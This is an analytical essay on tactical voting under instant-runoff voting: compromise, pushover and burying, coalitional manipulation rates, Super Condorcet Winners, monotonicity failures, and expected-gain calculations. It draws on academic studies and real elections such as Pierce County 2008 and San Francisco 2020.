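Five years earlier, Michael Gove's supporters had made a similar complaint about Boris Johnson's campaign. The party was then in government, so the winner would also become prime minister. Bush's (2019) *Boris Johnson wins fourth ballot as Jeremy Hunt slips to third place* and PoliticsHome's *Jeremy Hunt and Boris Johnson to face Tory leadership showdown* give the figures for the last two ballots of MPs, both held on 20 June.

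| | Fourth ballot | Fifth ballot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boris Johnson | 157 | 160 | +3 |
| Michael Gove | 61 | 75 | +14 |
| Jeremy Hunt | 59 | 77 | +18 |
| Sajid Javid | 34 | out | – |

Gove's allies suspected that Johnson's supporters had lent Hunt enough votes to eliminate Gove. City A.M.'s *Boris Johnson’s team denies ‘stitch up’ of Michael Gove* mentions two possible motives: keeping a fellow Brexit supporter out of the final, and revenge for Gove's part in ending Johnson's 2016 leadership bid.

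The evidence is somewhat stronger than in 2024 because some of Javid's supporters had said what they would do. The New Statesman counted five who had publicly backed Johnson, yet he gained only three votes. If all five kept their word, at least two of his earlier voters must have left him. Connolly reports in the Spectator that Javid's camp estimated its votes had split about evenly between Johnson and Gove, with only two or three going to Hunt. That split would have given Johnson about 15 more votes, so if that estimate is right, about a dozen of his earlier supporters voted for someone else.

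Hunt beat Gove by two votes, so two lent votes would have turned a tie into a win, and three would have reversed the order. But the estimate comes from a losing camp, and observers disagreed about what Javid's supporters would do. According to another New Statesman article, people had always expected them to favour Hunt, who seemed likely to fight a gentler campaign against Johnson. The Herald reports that many expected them to divide between Gove and Johnson.

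Gavin Williamson, who kept count of Johnson's supporters among MPs, denied beforehand that any votes would be lent. In PoliticsHome's *Gavin Williamson proves LBJ's first rule of politics*, the reporter was told that MPs should vote for whoever would make the best prime minister, but didn't believe it. The Herald reports that scores of MPs had apparently asked colleagues to cast their votes by proxy. An organiser who holds proxies can decide exactly how many votes to lend, without relying on a general appeal.

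If Johnson's side did lend votes, it took very little risk. He could have given Hunt another 84 votes in the fifth ballot and still finished ahead of Gove, by 76 to 75. Lending votes could not hurt him in the final either, because the party members decided it. Cleverly also led going into the last ballot of MPs, but he did not have enough votes to guarantee his place in the final, so he had none to spare.

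## How often a group could gain by misreporting

The worked counts show that each tactic can succeed in some electorate, but not how common such electorates are. Researchers usually measure this with the coalitional manipulation rate, which is the share of elections in a collection where some group of voters could gain by misreporting. In a mathematical model that draws preferences at random, the rate is the probability of such an election. If a rule has a rate of 4 per cent, then in 96 elections out of 100 no group of any size could have gained by misreporting, even if it had known every other ballot in advance.

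IRV has one of the lowest rates of manipulability in almost every comparison, although it is not monotonic and sometimes eliminates the Condorcet winner. Durand attributes most of this resistance to a single condition on the winner.

### The Super Condorcet Winner

A Super Condorcet Winner is a candidate whom more than 1/k of the voters prefer to all the others in every subset of k candidates that includes him, for every k from two up. With k = 2, this means that he beats each rival by a majority, so he is also the Condorcet winner. He also needs more than a third of the voters in any group of three, more than a quarter in any group of four, and so on.

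IRV always elects such a candidate if everyone votes sincerely, because the candidate in last place can never be above the average. Durand proves that no group can stop him by misreporting either. Suppose a group of voters who prefer another candidate, d, to the Super Condorcet Winner, c, tries to make d win. Then c must be eliminated in some round while d is still in the race. Let K be the set of candidates left in that round. The voters who rank c first within K all prefer c to d, so they have no reason to join the group, and their sincere ballots count for c. This gives c at least his sincere count in K, which is above average, so he can't be in last place and isn't eliminated. The same argument applies to every round, so d cannot win.

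With three candidates, a Super Condorcet Winner is a Condorcet winner with more than a third of the first places, and the lemma repeats Green-Armytage's earlier result. In larger fields, the lemma protects more candidates. A candidate with 15 per cent of the first places among ten can qualify if their share stays above average whichever other candidates are removed.

Neither of the two electorates used for compromise and pushover has a Super Condorcet Winner, but their sincere winners fall short in different subsets.

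| | Votes needed out of 100 | R (compromise example) | S (pushover example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against each rival alone | more than 50 | 40 against C, 55 against L | 55 against X, 74 against W |
| Among all three | more than 33⅓ | 40 | 29 |

R is weak only against C, so L's supporters can compromise to bring about a final between R and C. S beats each of the other two candidates head-to-head and is weak only while all three are in the race. To eliminate him, X's supporters have to use pushover to get both X and W past him in the same round.

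A weak subset does not guarantee that a group can change the winner. In the variant of the pushover example where only seven of S's 29 supporters prefer X to W, S still has fewer than a third of the first places. But no group can replace S under IRV, because X's supporters cannot give W enough votes to eliminate S and still have X beat W.

The lemma also covers the exhaustive ballot and the Benham and Tideman methods, which add a head-to-head check to IRV. With three candidates, Benham's method does slightly better than IRV. According to *Benham, a Condorcet method, compared to Instant Runoff*, every three-candidate election that allows unilateral tactical voting under Benham's method also allows it under IRV, but some allow it only under IRV.

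### When one ranking is more common than the rest

Durand compares voting rules using a model called Perturbed Culture. Each voter independently holds the ranking 1>2>…>m with probability θ, and otherwise holds a ranking drawn at random from all possible rankings of the m candidates. A higher θ means that opinion leans more towards the ranking 1>2>…>m. If θ is above zero and everyone in a large electorate votes sincerely, candidate 1 almost certainly wins under plurality, the two-round runoff and IRV.

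Each of these rules has a critical value of θ. As the number of voters grows, the manipulation rate tends exponentially fast to 1 if θ is below the critical value and to 0 if θ is above it.

Under plurality voting, candidate 1 has a share θ + (1 − θ)/m of the first places. A rival c can count on everyone who prefers c to candidate 1, which is a share (1 − θ)/2 of the electorate. If they all vote for c, they win when

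$$\frac{1-\theta}{2}>\theta+\frac{1-\theta}{m},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \theta<\frac{m-2}{3m-2}.$$

In a two-round runoff, that is not enough, because candidate 1 would beat c in the second round. The group has to get both c and some third candidate d past candidate 1. Voters outside the group give c no first places, and give d a share (1 − θ)/(2m). The group must therefore supply θ + (1 − θ)/m for c and θ + (1 − θ)/(2m) for d. It is large enough to do both only when

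$$\theta<\frac{m-3}{5m-3}.$$

Under IRV, the critical value of θ is 0 for any number of candidates. In every subset of k candidates that includes him, candidate 1's expected share is θ + (1 − θ)/k, which is above 1/k whenever θ is above zero. In a large electorate, he is therefore almost certainly a Super Condorcet Winner.

In the July 2026 comparison, Durand extends the calculation to most standard rules that use rankings, including the other elimination rules discussed earlier.

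| Rule | Critical value of θ | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | Limit as m grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-round runoff | (m − 3)/(5m − 3) | 0 | 9.1% | 14.9% | 20% |
| Baldwin, Nanson | (m − 2)/(4m − 5) | 14.3% | 20.0% | 22.9% | 25% |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 14.3% | 23.1% | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| Coombs | (m − 1)/(3m − 1) | 25.0% | 28.6% | 31.0% | 33.3% |

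For instance, if θ is 15 per cent and there are five candidates, a group can almost always manipulate a large election under plurality, Coombs, Baldwin or Nanson, but almost never under IRV or the two-round runoff.

Baldwin and Nanson do worse than IRV because they are open to burying. A group that misreports can lower the sincere winner's Borda score, whereas under IRV it cannot reduce the votes he already has in a given subset of candidates. In the pushover example, S has 129 Borda points, well above the average of 100, but X's supporters contribute 45 of them and can bring S down to 84 by ranking S last. To be safe, a candidate would have to stay above average in every subset even after all the supporters of any one rival had buried him. Durand calls such a candidate a Set-Safe Condorcet Winner.

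The model treats an electorate as one favoured ranking plus random noise, and no real electorate is like that. Durand defends it by comparing it to the Ising model of magnetism, which is wrong about a magnet's microscopic details but still explains why it loses its magnetism above a certain temperature. This defence holds only to the extent that the model ranks the voting rules in the same order as real data do.

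### When every ranking is equally likely

At θ = 0, every voter draws a ranking completely at random. Theorists call this case Impartial Culture, and many regard it as a worst case because no candidate has an advantage and margins are tiny. Kim and Roush proved in 1996 that under this model the manipulation rates of plurality, the Borda count and several other rules approach 1 as the electorate grows. In 1999, Lepelley and Valognes found that with three candidates the rate for both IRV and the two-round runoff stays well below 1.

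De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau proved in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (May 2026) that the two rules differ once there is a fourth candidate. The two-round runoff's rate then tends to 1, while IRV's stays below 1 for any fixed number of candidates.

An example with 2,400 voters shows why. Suppose 100 voters hold each of the 24 possible rankings of a, b, c and d, and a few extra ballots make c the sincere winner. Each candidate has about 600 first places, and 1,200 voters prefer a to c. Of those 1,200 voters, 840 now vote for a and the other 360 vote for b.

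| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round runoff, first vote | 840 | 660 | 600 | 300 |
| Two-round runoff, second vote | 1,240 | 1,160 | out | out |
| IRV, round 1 | 840 | 660 | 600 | 300 |
| IRV, round 2 | 840 | 760 | 800 | out |
| IRV, round 3 | 1,200 | out | 1,200 | out |

In the two-round runoff, c finishes third and is eliminated, and a wins the second round even if b's 360 tactical voters keep supporting b. Under IRV, d is eliminated first, and 200 of his 300 ballots pass to c. That brings c to 800, the average for three candidates, so a and b cannot both finish ahead of him. Instead, b is eliminated, and the few extra ballots give c the win over a in the final.

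With m candidates, the strategy against c in the two-round runoff works whenever the share of the group that votes for a is between 2/3 and (m − 1)/m. For four candidates, this range is 67 to 75 per cent. For three, both limits are 2/3, so no share falls between them.

For IRV, de Panafieu and colleagues prove that in large random electorates the absence of a Super Condorcet Winner almost always means that some group can manipulate the result. Every ranking has plenty of supporters in such an electorate, so a plot can find the few voters it needs to steer the count into the winner's weak subset, and a few more to spread the votes there so that he comes last. The manipulation rate is therefore the probability that no Super Condorcet Winner exists, which they computed for up to 14 candidates:

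| Candidates | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 16.9% | 34.7% | 49.9% | 62.2% | 78.5% | 88.0% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| Two-round runoff | 16.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For three candidates, one can also write the limit exactly:

$$\frac14-\frac{3}{4\pi}\arcsin\frac13\approx 0.169.$$

Majority cycles account for 8.8 percentage points of this. The other 8.1 points come from cases where a Condorcet winner exists but no more than a third of voters rank that candidate first.

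Green-Armytage's 2011 simulations agree closely. With 999 voters, IRV's rates for three to six candidates were 16.6, 34.1, 48.9 and 60.7 per cent. With four candidates, the two-round runoff's rate rose with the number of voters, from 28 per cent for nine voters to 67 per cent for 99 and 99.9 per cent for 999.

IRV has an advantage under Impartial Culture, but it is small with ten or more candidates. In practice, IRV is protected because voters usually lean towards a particular candidate.

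### Film ratings and election ballots

Durand tested the idea on two sets of preferences, one from Netflix users' ratings and the other from political election ballots that the reform group FairVote gathered.

| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Original sets of preferences | 2,243 | 162 |
| Sets after small random changes | 11,215 | 10,044 |
| With a Condorcet winner | 99.30% | 99.98% |
| With a Super Condorcet Winner | 94.05% | 96.20% |
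| Where no group can manipulate IRV | 95.87% | 96.30% |

Durand points out that a Super Condorcet Winner accounts for 98 per cent of the cases in which IRV is safe in the Netflix data and more than 99 per cent in the FairVote data. The condition is easy to meet despite looking demanding, because any candidate with a slight general advantage tends to be a little above average everywhere.

The 10,044 cases behind the FairVote figure are 62 variations on each of 162 elections, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Many voters had also left their rankings incomplete, and Durand filled in the missing places at random. Netflix users had no reason to misreport because they had no election to win, but choosing between films is not much like choosing between politicians.

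The 2026 comparison uses the same data to check how the rules rank. In the Netflix collection, Durand finds that IRV's rate stays below 12 per cent for every number of candidates from three to eleven. The rates of Baldwin and Nanson, which share a critical value, differ by less than half a percentage point in both collections for elections with at least five candidates. The two-round runoff has the same rate as IRV with three candidates, but its rate rises as the number of candidates grows, much as the formula predicts. FairVote's elections are much harder to manipulate than Netflix's, but the rules rank in nearly the same order.

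The Coombs rule is an exception, because groups can manipulate it more often than its critical value implies. Durand suggests this is probably because Perturbed Culture represents last places poorly. In the model, candidate 1 is no less likely to be ranked last than candidates 2 to m − 1, and only candidate m is ranked last more often. This weakness directly affects the Coombs rule, which depends entirely on last places.

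### Two real openings

*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) gives a more direct count, based on ballots from 182 American elections in which nobody had a majority on the first count. Leaving out the other elections misses no opportunities to gain by misreporting, because any winner with a first-count majority is a Super Condorcet Winner. In seven of the 182 (3.8 per cent), including Burlington and Alaska, some voters could have elected a candidate they preferred by compromising. In an eighth, pushover would have worked. These eight make up 4.4 per cent of the 182, and less than 3 per cent if one adds the hundred or more elections with a first-count majority. These are minimum figures, because the search could have missed some opportunities, and they assume that the recorded ballots were sincere.

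One of the seven was the 2008 race for county executive in Pierce County, Washington. With three candidates left, Bunney had 118,690 votes, McCarthy 92,208 and Goings 77,417. Goings was eliminated, and McCarthy beat Bunney by 136,346 to 132,292. McCarthy was the Condorcet winner, but had only 32.0 per cent of the votes in the three-way round. If between 14,792 and 26,481 of Bunney's supporters had put Goings first, McCarthy would have finished last and Goings would have beaten Bunney easily. 27,661 voters ranked Bunney first and Goings second, so more than half of them, but not quite all, would have had to switch.

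Pushover could have worked in San Francisco's District 7 election in 2020. In the three-way round, Engardio had 14,119 votes, Melgar 11,652 and Nguyen 10,855. Nguyen was eliminated and Melgar won. Melgar was the Condorcet winner, despite having only 31.8 per cent of the votes in the three-way round. Engardio would have beaten Nguyen by 18,169 to 16,563, so Engardio's supporters could have gained if enough of them had switched to Nguyen to eliminate Melgar. Graham-Squire and McCune show that 800 would have been enough. Their table of ballots shows that the plan would have worked only if 798 to 802 of them had switched. With fewer, Nguyen would not have overtaken Melgar, and with 803, Engardio would have had no lead over Nguyen in the final.

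### Compromising and burying counted separately

An overall rate does not show which tactic a rule is vulnerable to, so Green-Armytage tested tactics separately. The tests checked whether a challenger would win if everyone who preferred him to the sincere winner put him first, and whether the challenger would win if those voters all put the sincere winner last. One set of tests uses the American National Election Studies, whose respondents rated politicians from 0 to 100. Green-Armytage formed imaginary elections from every combination of the politicians rated in each presidential election year and averaged the results over the years.

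| Rule | Any tactic, 3 candidates | Any tactic, 6 | Compromise, 3 | Compromise, 6 | Burying, 3 | Burying, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 3.1% | 22.1% | 2.0% | 13.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Two-round runoff | 3.0% | 27.6% | 2.0% | 13.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Borda count | 55.3% | 92.1% | 20.2% | 64.8% | 29.7% | 53.8% |
| Coombs | 65.7% | 98.5% | 0 | 0 | 64.7% | 97.9% |

Under plurality voting, compromise would have worked in about 29 per cent of three-candidate elections and 70 per cent of six-candidate elections. Changing from plurality to IRV therefore removes most opportunities for compromise and adds none for burying. Changing to the Coombs rule removes compromise altogether, but with three candidates, burying would work more than twice as often under Coombs as compromise would under plurality.

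Real ballots show the same pattern for the Borda count. In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, Fox and Bruyns (2025) studied 421 American elections and found that compromise would have worked more often under their Borda variants than under IRV. They describe this as part of the trade-off for avoiding monotonicity failures.

The separate figures for IRV do not add up to its total, because some strategies work only if some of the group stay out or if its members cast different ballots. Green-Armytage also tested a tactic in which everyone in the group ranks the challenger first and the sincere winner last. Among the survey elections in which some strategy could work, this tactic succeeds in 60 per cent under IRV and 99 per cent under the Coombs rule. The other 40 per cent under IRV include cases of pushover and compromises that fail if too many voters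 join in, as in Pierce County. Opportunities to gain by misreporting are therefore rarer under IRV than under the Coombs rule, and harder to use.

IRV loses much of this advantage when political positions vary along only one dimension. In another set of simulations, Green-Armytage placed 99 voters and several candidates at random in a space of political issues, and each voter preferred the nearest candidate.

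| Number of issues | IRV, 3 candidates | Coombs, 3 candidates | IRV, 6 candidates | Coombs, 6 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 18.6% | 73.3% | 78.4% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 33.3% | 44.1% | 91.7% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 39.7% | 18.5% | 90.7% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 42.9% | 5.4% | 89.0% |

On a single left–right line, rivals on both sides can squeeze a popular centrist, leaving them few first places, like C in the compromise example. With more issues, candidates are less likely to stand directly between two others. The simulations also qualify the critical value of zero in Perturbed Culture, since adding voters does not stop a centrist from being squeezed. With four issues and three candidates, IRV's rate falls only from 5.2 per cent with nine voters to 3.0 per cent with 639, and it is still 2.9 per cent with 2,559.

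### How often monotonicity fails

A separate line of research estimates how often IRV elections contain a monotonicity failure. The published figures run from zero to more than half.

An upward failure occurs when the winner would lose if some voters ranked him higher. Let X be the winner, Y the other finalist and Z the candidate who drops out first. Miller shows that, with three candidates and complete rankings, an election has an upward failure if and only if Z has more than a quarter of the first places and would beat X head-to-head. X loses this way only if he takes enough first places from Y to push Y below Z without reaching a majority himself. Y and Z then have at least half of the first places between them, so Z, who has more than Y, must have more than a quarter. Z must also beat X in the final.

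Any election that passes this test is also open to compromise, because a majority prefers Z to the winner and could elect Z by ranking him first. But an election open to compromise need not pass the test. In the compromise example, C has exactly 25 of 100 first places, so ranking R higher cannot hurt R. The pushover example has no upward failure either, because W would lose to S. Neither example has a downward failure, in which a loser would win if some voters ranked him lower. The sincere ballots in both examples therefore show no monotonicity failure, although groups can manipulate both elections, so a low rate of monotonicity failure does not show that IRV is hard to manipulate.

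In theoretical estimates by Lepelley, Chantreuil and Berg (1996), between 1.76 and 4.51 per cent of three-candidate elections would have an upward failure, depending on the model of preferences. Ornstein and Norman (2013), in *Frequency of monotonicity failure under Instant Runoff Voting*, reported rates from 0.7 to 51 per cent. They simulated elections with 1,001 voters and two issues, and let the three candidates change position to seek more first-place votes.

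Ornstein and Norman found the highest failure rates in an electorate split into two camps, one 50 per cent larger than the other. Two candidates share the larger camp and get about 30 per cent each, so whichever is eliminated has more than a quarter of the first-choice votes. About half the time, the eliminated candidate would have beaten the other candidate from that camp. The lowest rates came from an electorate with five clusters of voters, where all three candidates rarely had more than a quarter of the vote each. Among elections where all three did, at least 15 per cent had failures under every set of assumptions.

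Close three-way races explain most of the disagreement between estimates. McCune and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, report that Miller's estimate from English general elections between 1992 and 2010 was 1.4 per cent overall but 33 per cent for extremely close contests. They also cite a study of 135 IRV elections in California and Burlington that found a single upward failure, in Burlington in 2009. That one election is 0.7 per cent of all the elections, 2.7 per cent of the 37 that went beyond the first count, and 7.7 per cent of the 13 with three competitive candidates.

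Counts of real ballots tend to give rates at the lower end of the range, because most elections are not close between three candidates. Graham-Squire and McCune found upward failures in 1.6 per cent of the 182 American elections and downward failures in 1.1 per cent. In a later American count, the figures were 2.2 and 1.6 per cent. In Scotland, McCune and Graham-Squire found some kind of failure in 62 of 1,079 local elections, but only 30 of the 1,079 filled a single seat, and the 62 include kinds of failure that cannot occur in single-seat elections.

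Defenders and critics of IRV can therefore both cite sound figures. The low figures describe the average election, but the higher ones are more relevant to a voter who already knows that three candidates each have between a quarter and a half of the vote.

### Regret rather than risk

Critics of the manipulation rate object that large groups cannot organise such misreporting. Engardio's supporters could not have arranged for 798 to 802 of them to vote for Nguyen, and nobody could have known beforehand how many were needed.

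De Panafieu and colleagues largely accept the objection, but reply that the rate is best understood as a measure of regret after the vote, not a forecast of strategic voting. Once the ballots are public, a group may discover that it would have done better by voting differently. Durand thinks such discoveries can undermine trust in the result, even if nobody tried to manipulate the election.

The reply is convincing for Alaska, where voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second could see afterwards that their sincere votes had helped elect their last choice. It is less convincing for San Francisco, where few voters can have regretted missing a chance that depended on the number of misreported ballots falling within a five-vote range. The rate counts each election once, regardless of how many people had to change their ballots or how precisely they had to coordinate.

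This weakness matters less when the rate is low, because the rate is an upper limit on how often real groups can succeed. A high rate is harder to interpret. Under the Coombs rule with six candidates, the rate is 98 per cent, so some group could almost always have gained by burying. But its members might not have known whom to bury, or too few of them might have joined in.

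## Should a single voter misreport? Expected gain, information and difficulty

The coalitional manipulation rate assumes a group that knows every other ballot. A single voter filling in a ranked ballot has only a few polls to go on and no group to act with. His ballot will almost certainly not change the result, and he cannot tell beforehand in which unlikely case it would. But he can compare possible ballots by working out what each would do in the cases where one vote changes the result.

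### Probability times stakes

A pivotal event is a near-tie in which one more ballot changes who is removed or who wins. The expected gain from a false ballot is a sum over these events:

$$\text{gain}=\sum_e P(e)\,\bigl[u(\text{winner with the false ballot})-u(\text{winner with the sincere ballot})\bigr].$$

P(e) is the probability the voter gives to event e, and u is the value he puts on each candidate's victory. *The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote in an Instant Runoff Voting Election* (Baltz, 2025) uses the same product of probability and change in utility to value casting an IRV ballot compared with staying at home.

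Only relative values matter, so a voter's favourite can have a value of 1, his last choice 0 and his second choice b, a number between 0 and 1. A voter with b = 0.8 likes his second choice nearly as much as his first. The size of the electorate has little effect on which ballot he should cast, because more voters make every near-tie less likely, which shrinks the gain from a false ballot but seldom changes its sign.

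### Twelve near-ties with three candidates

A voter who ranks A>B>C under IRV cannot do better than a sincere ballot in a close final. A near-tie for last place in the first round matters if the winner of the final depends on which of the two candidates survives to face the third.

| Nearly tied for last | Who would win the final | At stake | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | both would beat C | A or B | A (sincere) |
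| A and B | A would beat C, B would lose | A or C | A (sincere) |
| A and B | A would lose to C, B would win | B or C | B (compromise) |
| A and C | both would beat B | A or C | A (sincere) |
| A and C | A would beat B, C would lose | A or B | A (sincere) |
| A and C | A would lose to B, C would win | B or C | A (sincere) |
| B and C | both would beat A | B or C | B (compromise) |
| B and C | B would beat A, C would lose | A or B | C (pushover) |
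| B and C | B would lose to A, C would win | A or C | B (pushover) |

With the three possible finals, that makes twelve pivotal events, of which eight favour the sincere ballot, two compromise and two pushover. In the last row the weak opponent is the voter's own second choice, as Belinda was for Andrea's supporters in FairVote's example.

A near-tie can give different voters reasons to use different tactics. *The Strategy of Single Transferable Vote* (Carrasco, McLennan and colleagues, 2025) describes an electorate in which 40 per cent rank C first, 30 per cent rank A>B>C, 15 per cent B>A>C and 15 per cent B>C>A. A and B tie for last place. If A is eliminated, B beats C by 60 to 40, and if B is eliminated, C beats A by 55 to 45. A's supporters should therefore put B first, while C's supporters should put A first. The paper describes both moves as pushing a weak candidate into the final,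 but A's supporters are compromising, since they want B to win it. Their move is also twice as powerful per voter, because switching a vote from A to B changes the gap between those two candidates by two votes, while switching one from C to A changes it by only one.

### When the forecast changes the best ballot

In the compromise example, 35 of 100 voters rank L first, C second and R last. Suppose one of them is sure that R will reach the runoff and that C would beat R there, but is unsure whether L would. Let q be the probability that L would beat R, given that L and C are nearly tied for the other runoff place.

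If L survives the near-tie, the voter's expected value is q, his favourite's chance of winning the final. If C survives, he gets b, the value he places on his second choice. He should therefore put C first if b is greater than q. The other pivotal events don't affect this choice, because the ballots L>C>R and C>L>R count for the same candidate in any final against R.

Suppose b is 0.4 and the electorate grows to 100,000. A poll puts L on 45 per cent against R, with a standard error of five points, so q is about 16 per cent and the voter should compromise. A later poll puts L on 51 per cent, which raises q to 58 per cent, so he should go back to voting for L. If he expects L to lead C by ten points in the first round, with a standard error of six, his switch has about a 33 in a million chance of deciding which of them reaches the runoff. Under the first poll, compromising raises his expected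 utility by eight millionths of the difference in value to him between an L victory and an R victory. Under the second, it reduces his expected utility by six millionths of that difference.

Pushover needs a longer calculation because under IRV the lent vote can also do harm in the final. In the pushover example, X's supporters rank S second and W last, and S leads W by three points in the first round. Suppose one of them values an S victory at 0.6 and is sure that X will reach the final and would lose to S there. The standard error is three points for the first-round S–W gap and six points for the X–W gap in a final, and the errors are independent. The table gives the effect of lending one vote among 100,000, in millionths of the difference between an X victory and a W victory.

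| | X expected to beat W 60–40 | X expected to beat W 52–48 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from helping W past S | 32 | 12 |
| Loss from voting for W in the final | 0.1 | 17 |
| Net effect under IRV | +32 | −5 |
| Net effect in a two-round runoff | +32 | +12 |

If X has a comfortable lead over W, the voter should lend his vote under either rule. If the lead is narrow, he should lend it only in a two-round runoff, where he can return to X for the second vote. His preferences are the same in both columns.

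These cases assume that some results are certain, which leaves out most of the twelve near-ties. *pivotprobs*, a software package by Andrew Eggers, accounts for all twelve together. Its documentation works through an IRV race with 15,000 voters in which A and B are each expected to get 35 per cent of first places and C 30 per cent. The forecast is about as uncertain as one based on a random poll of 85 people. B is the expected Condorcet winner, and A is expected to beat C. One can calculate from the package's output how much each group must value its second choice for a false ballot to be worthwhile.

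| True ranking | Expected share | Best false ballot | Pays if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A>B>C | 30% | B>A>C | 0.81 |
| A>C>B | 5% | C>A>B | 0.58 |
| B>A>C | 20% | none | – |
| B>C>A | 15% | none | – |
| C>A>B | 10% | none | – |
| C>B>A | 20% | B>C>A | 0.20 |

Most C>B>A voters benefit from compromising on B, because C would probably lose to either rival. A>B>C voters must like B much more for compromise to be worthwhile, because A has a fair chance of winning. A>C>B voters can use pushover, voting for C, their second choice, to keep B, their last choice, out of the runoff.

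The A>B>C voters cannot profit from that tactic, although the near-tie it exploits is one of the two most probable in the race. Voting for C would turn a B victory into an A victory about 100 times in a million. But about 94 times in a million it would turn an A victory into a C victory in the final, a larger loss because it replaces their first choice with their last. It would also take a vote from A whenever he was close to elimination.

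### Five times the gain, but fewer gainers

Eggers and Nowacki made this kind of calculation for about 220,000 respondents in 160 election surveys. They took each person's preferences from the survey and supplied the beliefs themselves, varying how precisely a voter could foresee the result and how many of the others voted strategically. They measure a system's susceptibility to strategic voting as the average gain in expected utility from casting the vote with the highest expected utility instead of the sincere one. The gain is zero for voters whose best vote is sincere.

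When voters have fairly precise beliefs and few other voters are strategic, the average gain from misreporting is about five times as high under plurality as under IRV. Less precise beliefs and more strategic voting widen the gap. But when beliefs are precise and everyone else is sincere, the share of voters who could gain from misreporting is higher on average under IRV, and much higher for some sets of preferences.

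Both findings can be true because the average gain is the share of voters who gain multiplied by the average amount they gain. Suppose that 45 per cent of voters could gain under IRV and 30 per cent under plurality. For the average gain across all voters to be five times as large under plurality, those who gain under plurality would have to gain seven and a half times as much, on average, as those who gain under IRV.

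The electorate in Carrasco and colleagues' paper helps explain why so many IRV voters can gain by misreporting. When A and B are tied for last place, the 30 per cent who rank A first and the 40 per cent who rank C first could all do better by voting insincerely. By contrast, in a plurality race between two front-runners, only supporters of the trailing candidates have a reason to switch, and with three candidates they are at most a third of the electorate.

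But those plurality voters have much more to gain from misreporting. Under plurality, a sincere vote for a hopeless third candidate has no influence on which front-runner wins, whereas under IRV the ballot still counts in the final. A false IRV ballot can help only through its effect on the first round, and any loss it causes later reduces that gain. The gain is smaller still when the voter is less sure how others will vote, because the voter must then allow for more of the near-ties in which a sincere ballot is best.

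Eggers and Nowacki find that their main conclusions hold when they allow the voting system to affect people's preferences or the number of parties. But the results depend on the beliefs the researchers assigned to voters, and they describe what a well-informed voter could gain, which may be more than most voters would notice.

### The chance of changing the winner

Eggers and Nowacki's comparison might seem to conflict with later work by Baltz, who derives, for any number of candidates, the probability that a single IRV ballot changes the winner. Ballots that change only the order of elimination don't count. In simple simulations of two types of electorate, one with evenly spread support and one with support following a power law, this probability is similar under IRV and plurality.

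Baltz separates two ways for a ballot to be pivotal. It can elect a candidate because the voter ranked him, or it can elect somebody else. An invented set of ballots for Alaska's 2022 House race, with the libertarian Chris Bye as the fourth candidate, shows how the second can happen:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | Bye | Begich | Palin | Peltola |
| 30,000 | Begich | Bye | Palin | Peltola |
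| 60,000 | Palin | Peltola | Begich | Bye |
| 120,000 | Peltola | Bye | Begich | Palin |

Bye loses every tie and Palin wins every tie. On these ballots Bye drops out, then Begich, and Palin beats Peltola on a tie-break with 120,000 votes each. Now one more person votes, ranking Bye first, Begich second and Palin third. Bye has 30,001 votes, one more than Begich, so Begich drops out. Bye then has 60,001 to Palin's 60,000, so Palin drops out, and her ballots elect Peltola. By ranking Bye first, the new voter has changed the winner from Palin, his third choice, to Peltola, the only candidate he left unranked.

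An earlier version, Baltz's *The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an Instant Runoff Voting election* (2023), concluded from similar simulations that IRV neither increases nor decreases the incentive to vote strategically. The published letter suggests only that the two systems may offer similar opportunities to do so. Even this goes further than the figures support, because they compare voting with abstaining, and a sincere ballot can change the winner just as a false one can. The incentive to misreport depends on the difference between what a false ballot and a sincere one would achieve. For instance, a high chance of being pivotal in the final gives an IRV voter no reason to misreport.

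Baltz's simulations also rely on the strong simplifying assumption that candidates' totals in different rounds are independent, though Baltz acknowledges that a first-round total clearly carries information about the next one. The formula allows other assumptions, and real polling data could eventually replace the simulated electorates.

### Is the best ballot too hard to find?

In 1991 John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that deciding whether one voter can make a chosen candidate win under IRV is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very slow to find. Checking a ballot here only requires adding it and running the count. Finding one is harder because saving a candidate from elimination changes which candidates are in danger in the next round, so a choice that looks useful now may make the chosen candidate lose several rounds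 later. The proof shows that any problem in a large class of hard ones can be translated into an IRV election where a winning ballot exists only if the problem has a solution. A fast method for every such election would therefore solve all those problems quickly too.

Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, quotes Bartholdi and Orlin's view that the difficulty of manipulating this system made it apparently unique among those in actual use. They saw the difficulty as a form of protection. They also suggested that it might merely confuse less sophisticated voters, as Carrasco and colleagues mention.

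The difficulty of computing a successful misreport protects against manipulation only if the number of candidates can grow without limit. With three candidates there are six complete rankings, and with four there are 24, so a voter who knew the other ballots could try them all. With ten there are about 3.6 million, which a computer can still search.

The search doesn't need to try every possible ballot. A method that Walsh credits to Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang follows the count round by round. Whenever the voter's ballot isn't committed to a remaining candidate, the voter can either let the last-placed candidate be eliminated or save that candidate by ranking them next. A saved candidate keeps the ballot until they are eliminated, by which time at least two candidates are out. In the worst case, the search therefore grows by a factor of about 1.62 for each extra candidate, reaching somewhat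 over a hundred branches for ten candidates.

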